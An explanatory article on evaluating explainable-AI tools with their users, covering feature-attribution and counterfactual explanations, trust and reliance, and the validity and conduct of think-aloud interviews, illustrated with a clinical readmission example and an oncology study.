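# Evaluating AI explanation tools with think-aloud interviews and thematic analysis

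## What does it mean to evaluate an explanation tool with its users?

An explanation tool is software that shows a person why an AI model gave a particular output, or how the model behaves in general. Most of the models these tools explain have learned from past data to predict something, such as whether a borrower will repay or whether a scan shows a tumour. Many are too complex for anyone to follow from input to output, so a research field called explainable AI, or XAI, develops ways to explain them. Researchers can test an explanation tool by calculation alone. They can also give it to the doctors, scientists or data scientists who would use it, record what these people say while they work with it, and sort the transcripts into themes using thematic analysis, a family of methods for finding patterns of meaning in talk and text.

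### One prediction, five explanations

In an invented example, a 74-year-old woman is about to go home after treatment for heart failure. The hospital's model estimates a 38% chance that she will return within 30 days. Its estimate for the average patient is 15%, and the software flags everyone above 30%. Her doctor has to decide whether to arrange a nurse's visit, and wants to know where the 38% came from.

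The usual answer is a bar chart showing how much each of the model's inputs, called features, contributed to the prediction. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides the gap between the average prediction and the patient's among the features. Her chart might show +12 points for two admissions in the past year, +9 for poor kidney function, +5 for age and −3 for living with her daughter. Added to the average of 15, these give her prediction of 38. SHAP calculates each contribution by comparing predictions with and without the feature, over many combinations of the other features, and averaging the differences. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) produces a similar-looking chart by making many slightly altered copies of the patient, running the model on each, and fitting a simple formula that imitates the model for patients similar to her. The bars show the weights in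 that formula, which need not add up to the gap between the average prediction and hers.

A tool could give the doctor a rule instead. The Anchors method finds rules by searching for a short set of conditions under which the model almost always gives the same output. One rule might be that if a patient has had two or more admissions in a year and has poor kidney function, the model flags her at least 95% of the time, whatever her other details.

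A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the output. With one admission instead of two, the patient would have scored 29% and would not have been flagged. This describes the model correctly but doesn't help the doctor, because nobody can undo an admission. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Position* about age and race, where a counterfactual can match the model perfectly and still be useless in practice.

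Or the tool may show the three past patients most like her, two of whom came back within the month. Somebody chose how the software measures similarity, and the doctor might have chosen differently. Lastly, a language model can write a sentence saying that her risk is high mainly because of her recent admissions and her kidney function. This is probably the easiest form to read and the hardest to check. The doctor can't tell from the screen whether the model put the SHAP values into words or composed something plausible from the patient's notes.

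Researchers have tested some of these forms with users much more than others. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, found that 58 of 82 user studies used feature contributions, while 14 used example cases, ten used rules and eight used counterfactuals. So most of what researchers have learned from users, at least in medicine, concerns bar charts and, for images, heatmaps that colour the parts of a scan with the most influence on the output. Frank, Stevens and Engineer (2026), in *Evaluating Human factors Design in Clinician-Facing AI Applications*, found no study that had systematically evaluated explainability in tools built on language models.

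### Trust, reliance, usability and understandability

Four terms come up often in this work. Trust is a person's attitude that they can depend on a system. Reliance is whether they follow, check or reject its output. Understandability is how well they grasp what an explanation does and does not show. Usability is how easily and effectively they can use the tool for their work.

Published definitions of trust and reliance overlap. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 user studies, includes willingness to let the model decide in its definition of trust. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues define reliance as a willingness to give the machine control. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) separates the two more clearly, defining trust as the clinician's attitude and reliance as the extent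 to which outputs influence decisions. This distinction is worth keeping because researchers can study decisions from records but usually have to ask users about willingness.

On the ward, a doctor can easily have one of the four without the others. Suppose she trusts the tool, which has been right all month, but misreads the +12 as meaning that past admissions caused 12 points of her patient's risk. The chart doesn't show that. The +12 describes how the model arrived at its number, and sicker people go into hospital more often anyway. A colleague reads the same bars correctly, notices that the model has no input for the drug the patient started on Tuesday, and decides to ignore the 38%. Understanding the explanation has made him trust the prediction less, which may be the right response.

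Reliance can vary independently of understanding and trust. A junior doctor who thinks little of the model may still book a visit for every flagged patient, because she would have to justify a missing visit later. Her consultant may praise the tool and never open it. Usability is also distinct from understanding. A chart that opens in one click and takes ten seconds to read is pleasant to use even if everyone misreads it, and a clear chart behind a separate login will go unread.

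*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* describes the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation can foster unwarranted trust even when the advice it accompanies is wrong. To detect this, a researcher needs to know whether people relied on the advice as well as how much they trusted it, but Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues list 29 studies under trust and only two under reliance.

### Who wants the explanation

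The doctor in the example is a domain expert, someone skilled in the field where the model is used, who need not know any machine learning. The person who built the model is an ML practitioner, a term that covers anyone who builds, tests or maintains such models, including data scientists. The two can bring different questions to the same chart. The doctor wants to know whether the prediction is right for this patient and what to do about it. The data scientist sees the long bar for admissions and wonders whether the count includes the current stay, which would mean the data are faulty and every prediction is suspect.

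Moshkovitz and colleagues distinguish developers from domain experts by what each can change. A developer may use an explanation to alter the model's parameters or training data. A domain expert may want to impose a constraint, such as one for safety, but has no authority to retrain the model. Users also differ in how much time they have. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, point out that someone making a decision at the bedside must understand an explanation quickly, while a scientist may be willing to spend hours on one.

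It would be convenient if one group could stand in for the other, but few people belong to both. Of the 116 groups of participants in the healthcare studies, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found nine with knowledge of both the medical domain and machine learning. (For most groups the researchers never recorded what participants knew about machine learning, so the true number could be higher.)

### Three levels of evaluation

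Doshi-Velez and Kim also supplied the classification of evaluations that most later work uses. It depends on who takes part and what they do.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. A researcher picks a formal property to stand in for quality and computes it, such as how few bars the patient's chart needs or how far the prediction moves when the software deletes the features with the longest bars. Human-grounded evaluation gives lay people a simplified task. They might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from a patient's details and an explanation (forward simulation), or work out which detail would have to change for the flag to disappear. In forward simulation, the right answer is whatever the model outputs, even if the model is wrong about the patient.

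Application-grounded evaluation tests a tool with real users doing real tasks. For example, doctors plan discharges with the tool while the researcher checks whether they catch more of the model's errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask for a demanding baseline, which is how well human-written explanations help other people do the same task. They also allow a shorter or partial version of the task, which saves the experts' time and makes more of them willing to take part. A one-hour session with a busy doctor will usually need such a version.

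Doshi-Velez and Kim consider a computed proxy most appropriate once experiments with people have already validated the type of model or explanation in question. Until then, nobody knows whether a chart with fewer bars is any better for the doctor. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study with cardiovascular professionals, argues for application-grounded work in medicine because it stays close to clinical practice, and attributes its scarcity largely to the resources it requires.

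Interviewers who recruit real users and give them a realistic task have met only half of the application-grounded standard. The other half is measuring results, which for Doshi-Velez and Kim means outcomes such as errors identified, new facts found, or less discrimination. Moshkovitz and colleagues want evaluations to measure whether explanations improve performance on a task, rather than whether users find them plausible or satisfying. By that standard, a doctor's remark that the chart is really helpful is weak evidence that the tool works.

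I think the objection is right about what such a remark can prove, and it does not follow that researchers should stop listening.

The same researchers recommend a range of user studies, from interviews to controlled experiments. Interviews and experiments are suited to different questions. An experiment may show that the chart made no difference to doctors' decisions without showing why.

### Interviews, thinking aloud and contextual inquiry

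In a semi-structured interview, the researcher prepares open questions but may reorder them or follow up on an answer. Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) held 11 such interviews with clinicians in the Netherlands for their paper *Clinicians' Voice*, each lasting about half an hour. The interviews began with the clinician's own work, then covered hopes and worries about AI, and ended with reactions to three kinds of explanation for a toy example.

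In a think-aloud session, the participant does a task with the tool and says what they are thinking, while the researcher mostly keeps quiet. In contextual inquiry, the researcher goes to where people work, watches them do realistic work with the tool, and asks them questions about it as they go. The researcher can then see working conditions such as separate logins and ringing phones.

These methods can reveal misunderstandings that a rating scale would miss. Suppose the doctor who misread the +12 fills in a questionnaire such as the Explanation Satisfaction Scale and gives the chart four out of five. Her answer is honest, but the researcher learns nothing about her mistake from it. If she had talked while reading the chart, she might have revealed the mistake in her own words when she reached the bar that misled her, though how well such words reflect her actual thinking is a separate question.

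A scale also collects answers only to the questions it includes. In the 82 healthcare studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed, purely quantitative studies covered around four properties of an explanation on average, while studies that mixed numbers with interviews or similar methods covered almost seven. Only ten studies were purely qualitative, compared with 41 purely quantitative and 31 mixed. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found that many evaluations asked little more than a question like "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?"

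### How often anyone asks the users

The figure in the title of that last paper needs careful interpretation. Suh and colleagues worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research literature, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had wording in the title or abstract that suggested human testing. The team read those and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, included a human study.

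The count of 128 is a minimum, and the true number is probably much higher. The search for human testing matched "human" or "user" next to words such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". It did not include "user study" or "participants", so it would have missed an abstract that mentioned a user study with 20 participants but used none of the other phrases. Other counts suggest that it missed many. Rong and colleagues found their 97 papers at just nine conferences over five years, and the 82 healthcare studies come from a single field, so it is hard to believe that all of explainable AI produced only 128 in a decade. But Suh and colleagues fairly point out that even a tenfold undercount would raise the share only to 7%.

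Moshkovitz and colleagues examined a smaller pool of 617 recent papers, all mainly about explainability, from three leading machine-learning conferences. They used a language model to answer a fixed set of questions about each paper, and found that 11% claimed a user study. The share was 19% for related papers at a computer-vision conference and 20% for those at a language-processing conference. In a sample of 25 of the model's answers, 88% matched those of human readers, so differences of one or two percentage points mean little. The count also leaves out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

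Reviews in medicine report even higher shares. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) covered 371 studies. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* (Barki, Chouchen and colleagues, 2026) cites the results of an earlier review of 69 cancer studies by Mohamed and colleagues.

| Review | Pool of papers | What counted | Share |
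|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 with explainability terms | A human study, found through title or abstract | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 on explainability at machine-learning conferences | A claim to have run a user study | 11% |
| Mohamed and colleagues, in Barki and colleagues | 69 on explainable AI in cancer | Clinicians involved in development or evaluation | 17% |
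| Fotopoulos and colleagues | 371 on cancer imaging | Validation by experts or users | 28% |
| Al-Hammad and colleagues | 61 on dental imaging | Review of explanations by a clinician or expert | 46% |

Much of the rise from 0.7% to 46% comes from the two middle columns. The pools narrow from all papers that mention explainability to a few dozen on one clinical specialty, and the tests get easier to pass. A dentist looking over some heatmaps and finding them plausible counts as expert review. When Al-Hammad and colleagues applied a stricter test, a structured study with human readers, 16 of the 61 papers passed. Three measured usability and one measured trust.

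Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues kept 82 of the 274 healthcare papers that reached their last round of screening, but this 30% should not be included in the comparison as a testing rate. They had searched for words such as "user" and "evaluation", so the ratio reflects their search.

Evaluations that include clinicians seldom include many of them. Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, looked at 31 evaluations of clinical decision tools and found that samples were typically smaller than 25. Röber and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 512 articles by Saarela and Podgorelec. Almost 60% of those articles contained no evaluation, and 8% contained a qualitative evaluation with domain experts.

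## Can what people say while thinking aloud be believed?

Looking at the chart for the 74-year-old patient, the doctor says, "It's mostly her admissions, which makes sense, so I'll book the nurse." This is good evidence that the doctor noticed the admissions bar and reasonable evidence that she agreed with it, but much weaker evidence that the bar is why she booked the visit. She may have decided from the patient's notes before she opened the chart. Psychologists have argued about remarks like this since the 1970s, mostly over whether people can correctly name the causes of their own decisions.

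### Reasons that feel like memories

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people explaining their own behaviour often infer a plausible cause rather than remember the actual one. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and picked the best. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

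A second experiment also tested people who had no memories to draw on. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts, such as whether she was attractive, had superb grades or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. They compared readers who saw a fact with readers who didn't, to calculate how much the fact really affected opinions of her. They also asked the readers how much each fact had influenced them.

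The readers' answers about which facts affected how much they liked the applicant were useless, with a correlation of −0.31 with the real effects (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none). The correlation was 0.94 for their answers about what affected how intelligent they thought she was. But a separate group, who never saw the file and guessed how such facts would influence a person, scored 0.98 on intelligence. The readers could therefore have answered accurately from common knowledge, such as that good grades make someone seem clever, without examining their own thinking.

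The same comparison would be a useful check on interviews about explanation tools. Suppose doctors who have used the chart say they trusted it because it agreed with their clinical knowledge, and doctors who have only heard it described predict the same answer. The users may still be right about themselves, but their answer adds little to what doctors could guess without using the chart.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also acknowledged that their studies did not rule out that people could sometimes report a mental process accurately, for instance if a researcher interrupted them in the middle of it. Critics who reanalysed the job-applicant data objected to the statistics and found signs that the readers had some access to their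 own reasoning.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, described the earlier article as perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, but said that nobody had an experimental programme continuing it. In their own experiments, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the one they had rejected. Most people didn't notice the swap and went on to explain why they had chosen that face. Their reasons for choices they had never made differed very little from their reasons for real ones. This evidence is harder to dismiss than the stocking experiment, because it doesn't require inferring the true cause from group averages.

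### What people can report

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, largely accepted the 1977 findings but drew a different lesson from them. Their theory, which they later expanded into the book *Protocol Analysis*, starts from short-term memory, now more often called working memory, which holds whatever a person is attending to, perhaps four familiar items at a time. People can put its contents into words, but they can't report something that never entered it. If a researcher insists on an answer anyway, they will infer one.

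Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head can tell you when they reach 315, because they have to remember that number for the next step. If asked how they know that 3 and 4 make 7, they have nothing to report, because the answer came straight from long-term memory.

Nisbett and Wilson agreed with Ericsson and Simon more than the titles of their articles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to, what they feel, what they plan and what intermediate results they have reached. Ericsson and Simon pointed out that their theory allows people to report exactly these things. They also argued that many of the 1977 questions required information nobody could have stored. A person who has read a story once, for example, has no memory of how it would have affected them with a paragraph missing. Ericsson and Simon's complaint that researchers often asked too late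 is less convincing, since Nisbett and Wilson described most of the questioning as immediate, often within seconds.

Ericsson and Simon divided talk into three levels according to how much extra mental work it requires.

At level 1, people voice thoughts that are already in words. The doctor might mutter "thirty-eight, and the cut-off's thirty". At level 2, they put something non-verbal into words, as in "that top bar's much longer than the others". This takes a little effort and may slow them down, but they are still reporting what they were already attending to. At level 3, they select, interpret or explain, as in "I trust it because it's picked up on her kidneys". To say this, the doctor may have to think about something the task didn't require. So only level 3 talk should change the course of a person's thinking. In the strict procedure, the researcher asks people to say what they are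 thinking and then only reminds them to keep talking.

The wording of a question affects how strong the answer is as evidence. If the researcher asks "Did you use the kidney bar?" and the doctor says yes, she could have said so without remembering anything. "Which bars did you use?" is better, because she has to name them herself. An unprompted remark such as "kidneys, plus nine, that'll be Monday's bloods" is the best evidence, because it is hard to account for unless she was looking at that bar and thinking about it.

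### Does talking change the thinking?

In a 1973 experiment by Karpf, which Ericsson and Simon later reviewed, 40 people thought aloud while working out which features distinguished pairs of letters, and 20 worked in silence. People in both groups solved about the same number of problems, but those who thought aloud took roughly 50% longer.

Asking people for reasons, by contrast, improved their performance. Gagné and Smith gave people the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, and required some of them to state a reason for every move. Those people needed fewer moves during practice and did much better on a harder version afterwards. A follow-up by Wilder and Harvey found a similar benefit when people stated their reasons silently, so the improvement seems to have come from the reasoning rather than the speaking.

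Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) later pooled 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who talked while doing a task with people who did it silently. Plain thinking aloud had an average correlation with performance of −0.03, indistinguishable from zero. Performance improved when researchers asked people to describe or explain their thoughts. Both procedures tended to slow people down. Ericsson had helped devise the theory being tested, but an independent review, *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019), reported the same contrast between the two procedures.

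They also described an exception on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete visual patterns. Older adults who simply thought aloud gained the equivalent of 11 IQ points, while younger adults gained nothing, and nobody has explained the difference. Thinking aloud can therefore affect scores on a particular task or in a particular group even if its average effect is zero. An unchanged score also doesn't prove that thinking aloud left people's thinking unchanged, since a doctor can reach the same decision through different reasoning.

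Researchers have long disagreed about whether thinking aloud interferes with solving puzzles that require a flash of insight. *Progressing the Development of a Collaborative Metareasoning Framework* describes experiments in which thinking aloud made people less likely to solve such puzzles, apparently because they concentrated on obvious features that were easy to put into words. Other experiments have not found the effect. Ericsson (2002) attributed the effect to procedures that tell people what they must describe, rather than letting them voice their thoughts freely.

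More recent tests have mostly found that thinking aloud does little harm. In 2023, researchers gave 201 people verbal trick questions, in person and online, and thinking aloud didn't lower their scores. *Discrepancy between performance and feedback affects mathematics student teachers' self-efficacy* reports 54% correct in a study without thinking aloud and 58% in one with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison is weak, though, because participants weren't randomly assigned between the two studies.

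Thinking aloud may have a greater effect on people who inspect software for a living. In *The impact of thinking aloud on usability inspection* (2020), analysts predicted which problems users would have with a system. Those who worked silently predicted more problems, but a larger share of the think-aloud group's predictions were correct. A data scientist looking for faults in a model does similar work and might also become more careful when thinking aloud. None of these experiments involved an explanation tool.

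### Strict and relaxed procedures

Usability testers, who look for a product's faults by watching people use it, adopted thinking aloud from psychology but not the rules that came with it. Boren and Ramey (2000) compared the theory with testers' guidebooks and with what testers did in the field, and found that practice had departed from the theory. They attributed much of this to a difference in purpose. Psychologists want an undisturbed record of someone's thinking, while testers want to know what is wrong with the product and have to step in when a prototype crashes or a user gets stuck. Boren and Ramey also thought it unnatural for people to talk to a listener who never responds, and suggested small acknowledgements such as "mm-hm".

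Many testers ask users not only to think aloud but also to share their feelings, expectations, reflections and ideas for redesign, according to the article *Usability Testing*. *Talking About Thinking Aloud* describes the growth of an interactive style in which the moderator asks probing questions, a practice Ericsson and Simon warned against.

*Scrutinising usability evaluation* (Hertzum, Hansen and Andersen, 2009) compared strict thinking aloud, relaxed thinking aloud and silence among people using websites. The strict procedure made tasks take longer but otherwise changed little. With the relaxed procedure, people also moved around the sites more, scrolled more and found the work more mentally demanding. *The Impact of two different think-aloud instructions in a usability test* (Zhao, McDonald and Edwards, 2012) found no difference in task performance between a neutral instruction and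 one that asked for explanations, but with only eight people in each group, it could easily have missed a difference.

Researchers can avoid disturbing the task by using retrospective thinking aloud, in which people work in silence and report their thoughts afterwards, usually while watching a recording. In 2003, Dutch usability researchers compared this with concurrent thinking aloud, in which people talk as they work, using an online library catalogue. The two methods uncovered similar sets of problems, but the concurrent group revealed more of them through visible difficulties and the retrospective group revealed more through what they said. The concurrent group also did worse at the tasks, which is evidence against the view that simply voicing thoughts is harmless, at least when the task is hard.

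Delaying a retrospective account gives people time to forget. When they try to recall one case out of many similar ones, they may confuse it with the others or fill the gaps with what they usually do. In another comparison, people who gave their retrospective account straight after each task explained more of their actions and expectations than people who waited until the end of the session. They may have remembered more, or they may have found it easier to construct explanations, which someone watching a recording of herself can do much as a stranger would.

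MeasuringU, a company that researches how people use websites and other products, reviewed five small published studies with a moderator present and found that thinking aloud generally made no difference to task time. In 2022 it ran ten experiments online without a moderator. Using data from several studies, it puts the average increase in task time at about 20%. Most other measures hardly changed, but about twice as many people dropped out. The extra time could be a problem when evaluating an explanation tool, even if accuracy stays the same, because a doctor who spends longer on the chart than she would on the ward may also understand it better.

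*Thinking aloud in the presence of interruptions and time constraints* reports that even level 1 and 2 talk altered the effect of interruptions on how many tasks people solved and how long they took. People who were thinking aloud also took longer to respond to an interruption. Thinking aloud did not alter the effect of time pressure. In a real workplace, a researcher doing contextual inquiry may therefore change how a doctor copes with ringing phones.

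### "Why do you trust this?"

This is a natural question to ask a doctor who has just accepted the model's 38%, but it has three faults. It assumes that she trusts the prediction, when she may simply have had no reason to object. It asks for a cause, which is what people report least reliably. It also asks for level 3 talk, so it can create the understanding the researcher wants to measure. If she only glanced at the chart before deciding, the question may prompt her to go back, read the bars properly and work out an answer. The transcript will then show that she understands the chart, even though she didn't when she made her decision.

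Asking "What does this bar mean to you?" carries the same risk. The question works well if the researcher wants to know whether doctors can understand the chart when they try. To find out whether they understand it in ordinary use, the researcher should ask after the decision, and preferably after the last case, because working out the answer for one patient will help the doctor with the next.

Giving reasons may also shift a person's judgement. Wilson and Schooler argued in 1991 that people who have to justify a choice look for the option with the best reasons behind it instead of the best option. A chart of feature contributions gives a doctor ready-made reasons, while her sense that the patient looks frail is harder to defend aloud. If she knows she will be asked to explain her decision, she may rely on the chart more than she normally would.

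Replacing the question with a rating scale doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In experiments by Double and Birney, asking people to rate their confidence during a reasoning test raised the scores of those who were already confident in their reasoning and lowered the scores of those who weren't. The effect seemed to depend partly on the word "confident", since using "likely" instead weakened the effect. Asking for a trust rating after every patient may therefore affect the next decision.

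The doctor's reasons are still worth knowing, because they are what she would tell a colleague or the patient's family if she had to defend her decision. But it is a mistake to report them as the causes of what she did.

| What the researcher has | What it can support | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted talk during the task | She noticed this part of the explanation and read it this way | That it changed her decision |
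| Her account of one case, straight afterwards | The steps she remembers taking | That she left nothing out or tidied nothing up |
| Her answer to "why do you trust this?" | The reasons she finds convincing and would give to others | That she had those reasons when she decided |
| Her answer to "would you rely on it?" | Her present attitude and expectations | What she will do at work |

To find out whether the chart changes decisions, researchers have to compare decisions made with it and without it. A doctor can't make that comparison by introspection, because she saw each patient either with the chart or without it, not both.

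### When experts have little to say

As people practise a task, they stop holding some of its steps in working memory. A student may search a scan region by region and be able to describe the search, while an experienced radiologist recognises the tumour at once and can say only that it's there. Ericsson and Simon expected people to report little while doing highly practised tasks. They noted that people often fail to mention the information that leads them directly to the right action, and that a study of chess grandmasters had found something similar.

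*What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, a study of medical diagnosis, says that thinking aloud might prompt physicians to draw inferences they would not otherwise have drawn, or to say what they think the researcher would approve of.

Counting what people say is a risky way to compare experts with beginners. If junior doctors talk about the AI's heatmap on every scan and their consultant never mentions it, she may be ignoring it, or she may be taking it in too quickly to comment. Eye-tracking can show whether she looked at it, but not how she interpreted it. A more direct test is to give her scans on which the heatmap highlights the wrong area and see whether her diagnosis changes.

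## How is a think-aloud session run?

A think-aloud session with the doctor using the readmission chart might last 40 minutes, and she would spend perhaps half of that reviewing patient cases. The rest is for consent, practice and closing questions, each of which prevents a mistake that would make the transcript harder to trust.

Anjara, Janik and colleagues (2023) described their sessions in detail from start to finish in *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols*. They were testing a tool that predicts whether lung cancer will return after treatment. Its model was 68% accurate on 200 patients who were not in its training data. The tool explained each prediction by showing a few past patients with similar records who had influenced the score. The researchers invited 20 oncologists from the hospital that was going to use the tool, and 11 agreed to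 take part. One of them had helped develop the model, so the analysis covers the other ten.

### Choosing and piloting the cases

Experts say little about easy cases, and bizarre ones lead them to talk about problems they seldom meet at work. *The think aloud method*, a practical guide to the procedure, recommends having another expert pick the cases and asking participants afterwards whether any seemed unusual. Anjara and colleagues asked an oncologist outside the study to choose two patients, one straightforward and one complex. They kept both out of the model's training data, because a model can look misleadingly good on patients it was trained on.

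In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied how 25 intensive-care doctors used AI information when treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They wanted cases on which doctors would disagree, so they searched thousands of records for patients with abnormal measurements in several organ systems. They then looked for situations that a specialist on the team had described, such as a patient with heart failure and borderline blood pressure who had already received a lot of fluid. Hard cases like these give the AI a chance to change a doctor's mind, but they also make a tool look more useful than it would on an ordinary day, when most of its advice covers what the doctor already knows.

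A pilot session catches unclear instructions and tasks that take too long. Anjara and colleagues ran theirs with a machine-learning researcher and an independent oncologist. But a pilot can miss problems with the interviewer. In a study of *The Family Involvement in Care Questionnaire*, the researchers planned to say nothing during the task except "think out loud". The first interview, which served as the pilot, revealed no problems with the instructions. But when the researchers analysed the whole first round, they found that the interviewer had asked other questions on 26 occasions, because a pause in an online call might have meant a technical fault. They wrote standard questions for the second round. They could have found the problem much sooner if a colleague had listened to the first two or three recordings before the next interview.

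### Consent and practice

Consent protects participants and also affects what they are willing to say. The guide warns that experts may reason more neatly than usual while being recorded, because they are embarrassed by how untidy their reasoning is or afraid that their boss will hear about a mistake. It therefore advises researchers to explain that the data are confidential and that natural talk matters more than talk the researcher can follow.

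Anjara and colleagues recruited participants through a go-between, who emailed the information leaflet and arranged the calls but did not join them. Accepting the video invitation counted as consent, and the researchers asked for consent again at the start of the call. It is easier to refuse a go-between than an interviewer who asks in person. However, the go-between was a computer scientist on the project and knew who had taken part, which may have discouraged some oncologists from being blunt.

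The researcher then gives the participant instructions. The University of Edinburgh's *think aloud design kit* includes a script in which the researcher asks people not to plan or explain what they say, and adds, "Just act as if you were alone, speaking to yourself loudly." The aim is to stop participants from explaining their reasoning to the researcher.

Most people need practice at thinking aloud. Anjara and colleagues set two practice tasks, one of which was to say aloud what they had thought that morning while choosing which shoes to wear. After each task, the researchers gave participants feedback on the difference between a thought and an analysis of a thought. "It is raining outside, so I should not wear white shoes" was a thought. A participant who said they had chosen brown shoes because rain wouldn't mark them was giving an analysis. Both statements contain a reason, but the first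 is part of making the decision and the second justifies it afterwards. Without this feedback, people tend to give the explanations that Ericsson and Simon classed as level 3 talk.

The shoe task had the oncologists practise remembering rather than thinking aloud, because they had chosen their shoes hours earlier. A small puzzle avoids this problem because people can voice their reasoning as it happens. One in the guide describes a bottle of wine that costs £5, where the wine costs £4.50 more than the bottle, and asks for the price of the bottle. People often blurt out 50p, notice that something is wrong and then work out that the answer is 25p.

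The guide also suggests practising on something similar to the real task. In *Clinical decision-making and adaptive expertise in residency*, trainee emergency doctors practised while preparing to see another patient, and the interviewer corrected them if they gave rationales instead of thoughts. For the readmission chart, doctors could practise on a sheet of blood results, since practising on the chart itself would teach them to read it before the study began.

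*Practices and Challenges of Using Think-Aloud Protocols in Industry* reports a 2018 survey of professionals who design and test products. Of the 169 who used thinking aloud, 61% almost never ran a practice session. Without one, participants are still getting used to thinking aloud during the first real case, and the researcher can't tell whether a participant said little because the explanation was clear or because talking aloud felt odd.

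### Showing the tool in stages

The oncologists then watched a one-minute video about the tool's purpose. It didn't describe how the model worked or which variables the display contained, because the researchers wanted the oncologists to give their own interpretations rather than repeat the researchers' words.

For the straightforward patient, the researchers first showed only the score, a 61% risk of relapse, and asked, "Can you tell me what you are thinking?" They then added the explanation, said that it concerned the same patient, and asked again. If both had appeared together, a complaint such as "this isn't enough to go on" could have referred to either one. For the complex patient, the researchers showed the score and explanation together, so they could separate reactions to the two only for the straightforward patient.

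Researchers can also ask participants for their own judgement before showing them the AI's score. In the pilot study described in *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025), eight clinicians read each patient's history, made their own diagnosis and named the features that had influenced them most before seeing the AI's output and explanation. They repeated this for ten patients. Recording the diagnosis first guards against mistaking agreement for influence, since a doctor who had already reached the same conclusion can't have got it from the AI. However, people may defend an answer they have just given, whereas on the ward they might open the AI's chart before forming a view.

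### Keeping quiet

The only reminder the guide allows is "Keep on talking", and Choi and Arguello (2026) used almost the same words. In the hospitalisation study *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, the researcher waited for about ten seconds of silence before stepping in. A fixed wait helps because interviewers are otherwise most tempted to interrupt when the participant is struggling, which is often when the explanation has failed.

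*Think aloud protocol can influence results of usability testing* (2013), a US government account of an experiment, gives examples of more active coaching. One is "Did you notice that link up here?" If the interviewer asked the doctor "Did you notice the kidney bar?" about the readmission chart, nobody could know whether she would have noticed it on her own. Another example is "You're doing great", which she may take as confirmation that she has read the chart correctly. In the industry survey, 78% of those who used thinking aloud prompted participants with questions.

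Participants also ask questions. If the doctor asks what +12 means, answering will help her understand the chart, and the session will no longer test whether she can understand it on her own. The researcher can say that they will come back to the question at the end, and write it down because it shows that the chart was unclear.

Reminders can also be built into the material. *How do people interpret information about colorectal cancer screening* used a leaflet with 66 red dots, and readers had to comment at each one. Earlier research had found that this method uncovered more confusion. It might work well for a language model's explanation that runs to several paragraphs. Because the dots make people stop at sentences they would normally skip, the method can show whether they understand the text but not whether they would read it.

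### Closing questions and recording

After the oncologists had reviewed both patients' cases, Anjara and colleagues asked them five questions with two possible answers each: whether the system was confusing or not, overwhelming or not, missing something or complete, useful or not, and misleading or clear. They also asked whether the oncologists would use it in their current work and whether they would recommend it to a colleague.

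Asking these questions last avoids prompting participants to use words such as "confusing" while they think aloud. Asking everyone the same questions also lets researchers count how many participants hold each view. If seven of ten oncologists complain about clutter unprompted, the other three may have been content or may not have thought to mention it. But two-way answers lose detail. Someone who found one table slightly unclear and someone who understood nothing both have to choose "confusing", and because the questions are about the whole system, the answers don't identify which part is at fault.

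Anjara and colleagues recorded only sound, which may not show which patient or number a participant meant by "this one doesn't make sense". Sivaraman and colleagues also recorded the screen, and marked on the transcripts when each doctor engaged with each piece of AI information. The guide also advises recording the instructions and practice, so that someone can later check whether the interviewer followed the procedure.

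*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) used Zoom's AI to summarize its follow-up interviews, but only for quick inspection, and kept the recordings as the primary record. This is sensible because a summary is likely to drop the false starts and half-finished sentences in which people reveal that they have misread something.

### What the oncologists said

Anjara and colleagues sorted the transcripts into five themes. In the first, "concept/execution gap", the oncologists liked the idea of the tool but doubted that this version could deliver it. Once the explanation appeared beside the score, seven of the ten said they were confused or misled. Only three understood that the similar patients were there to explain the prediction.

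The second theme, "manifestation of process", was whether the display showed that the model had done any analysis. According to the screen, the score drew on more than 1,000 patients, but only two or three were shown. One oncologist asked whether the tool had compared the patient with just those or with a bigger group. Others thought the tool was repeating information they had entered into the records themselves.

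This misreading is the most valuable finding in the study. Nobody had asked how many patients the score was based on, so the researchers can't have suggested it, and a questionnaire written in advance would probably not have covered it. The developers also learn from it what to fix.

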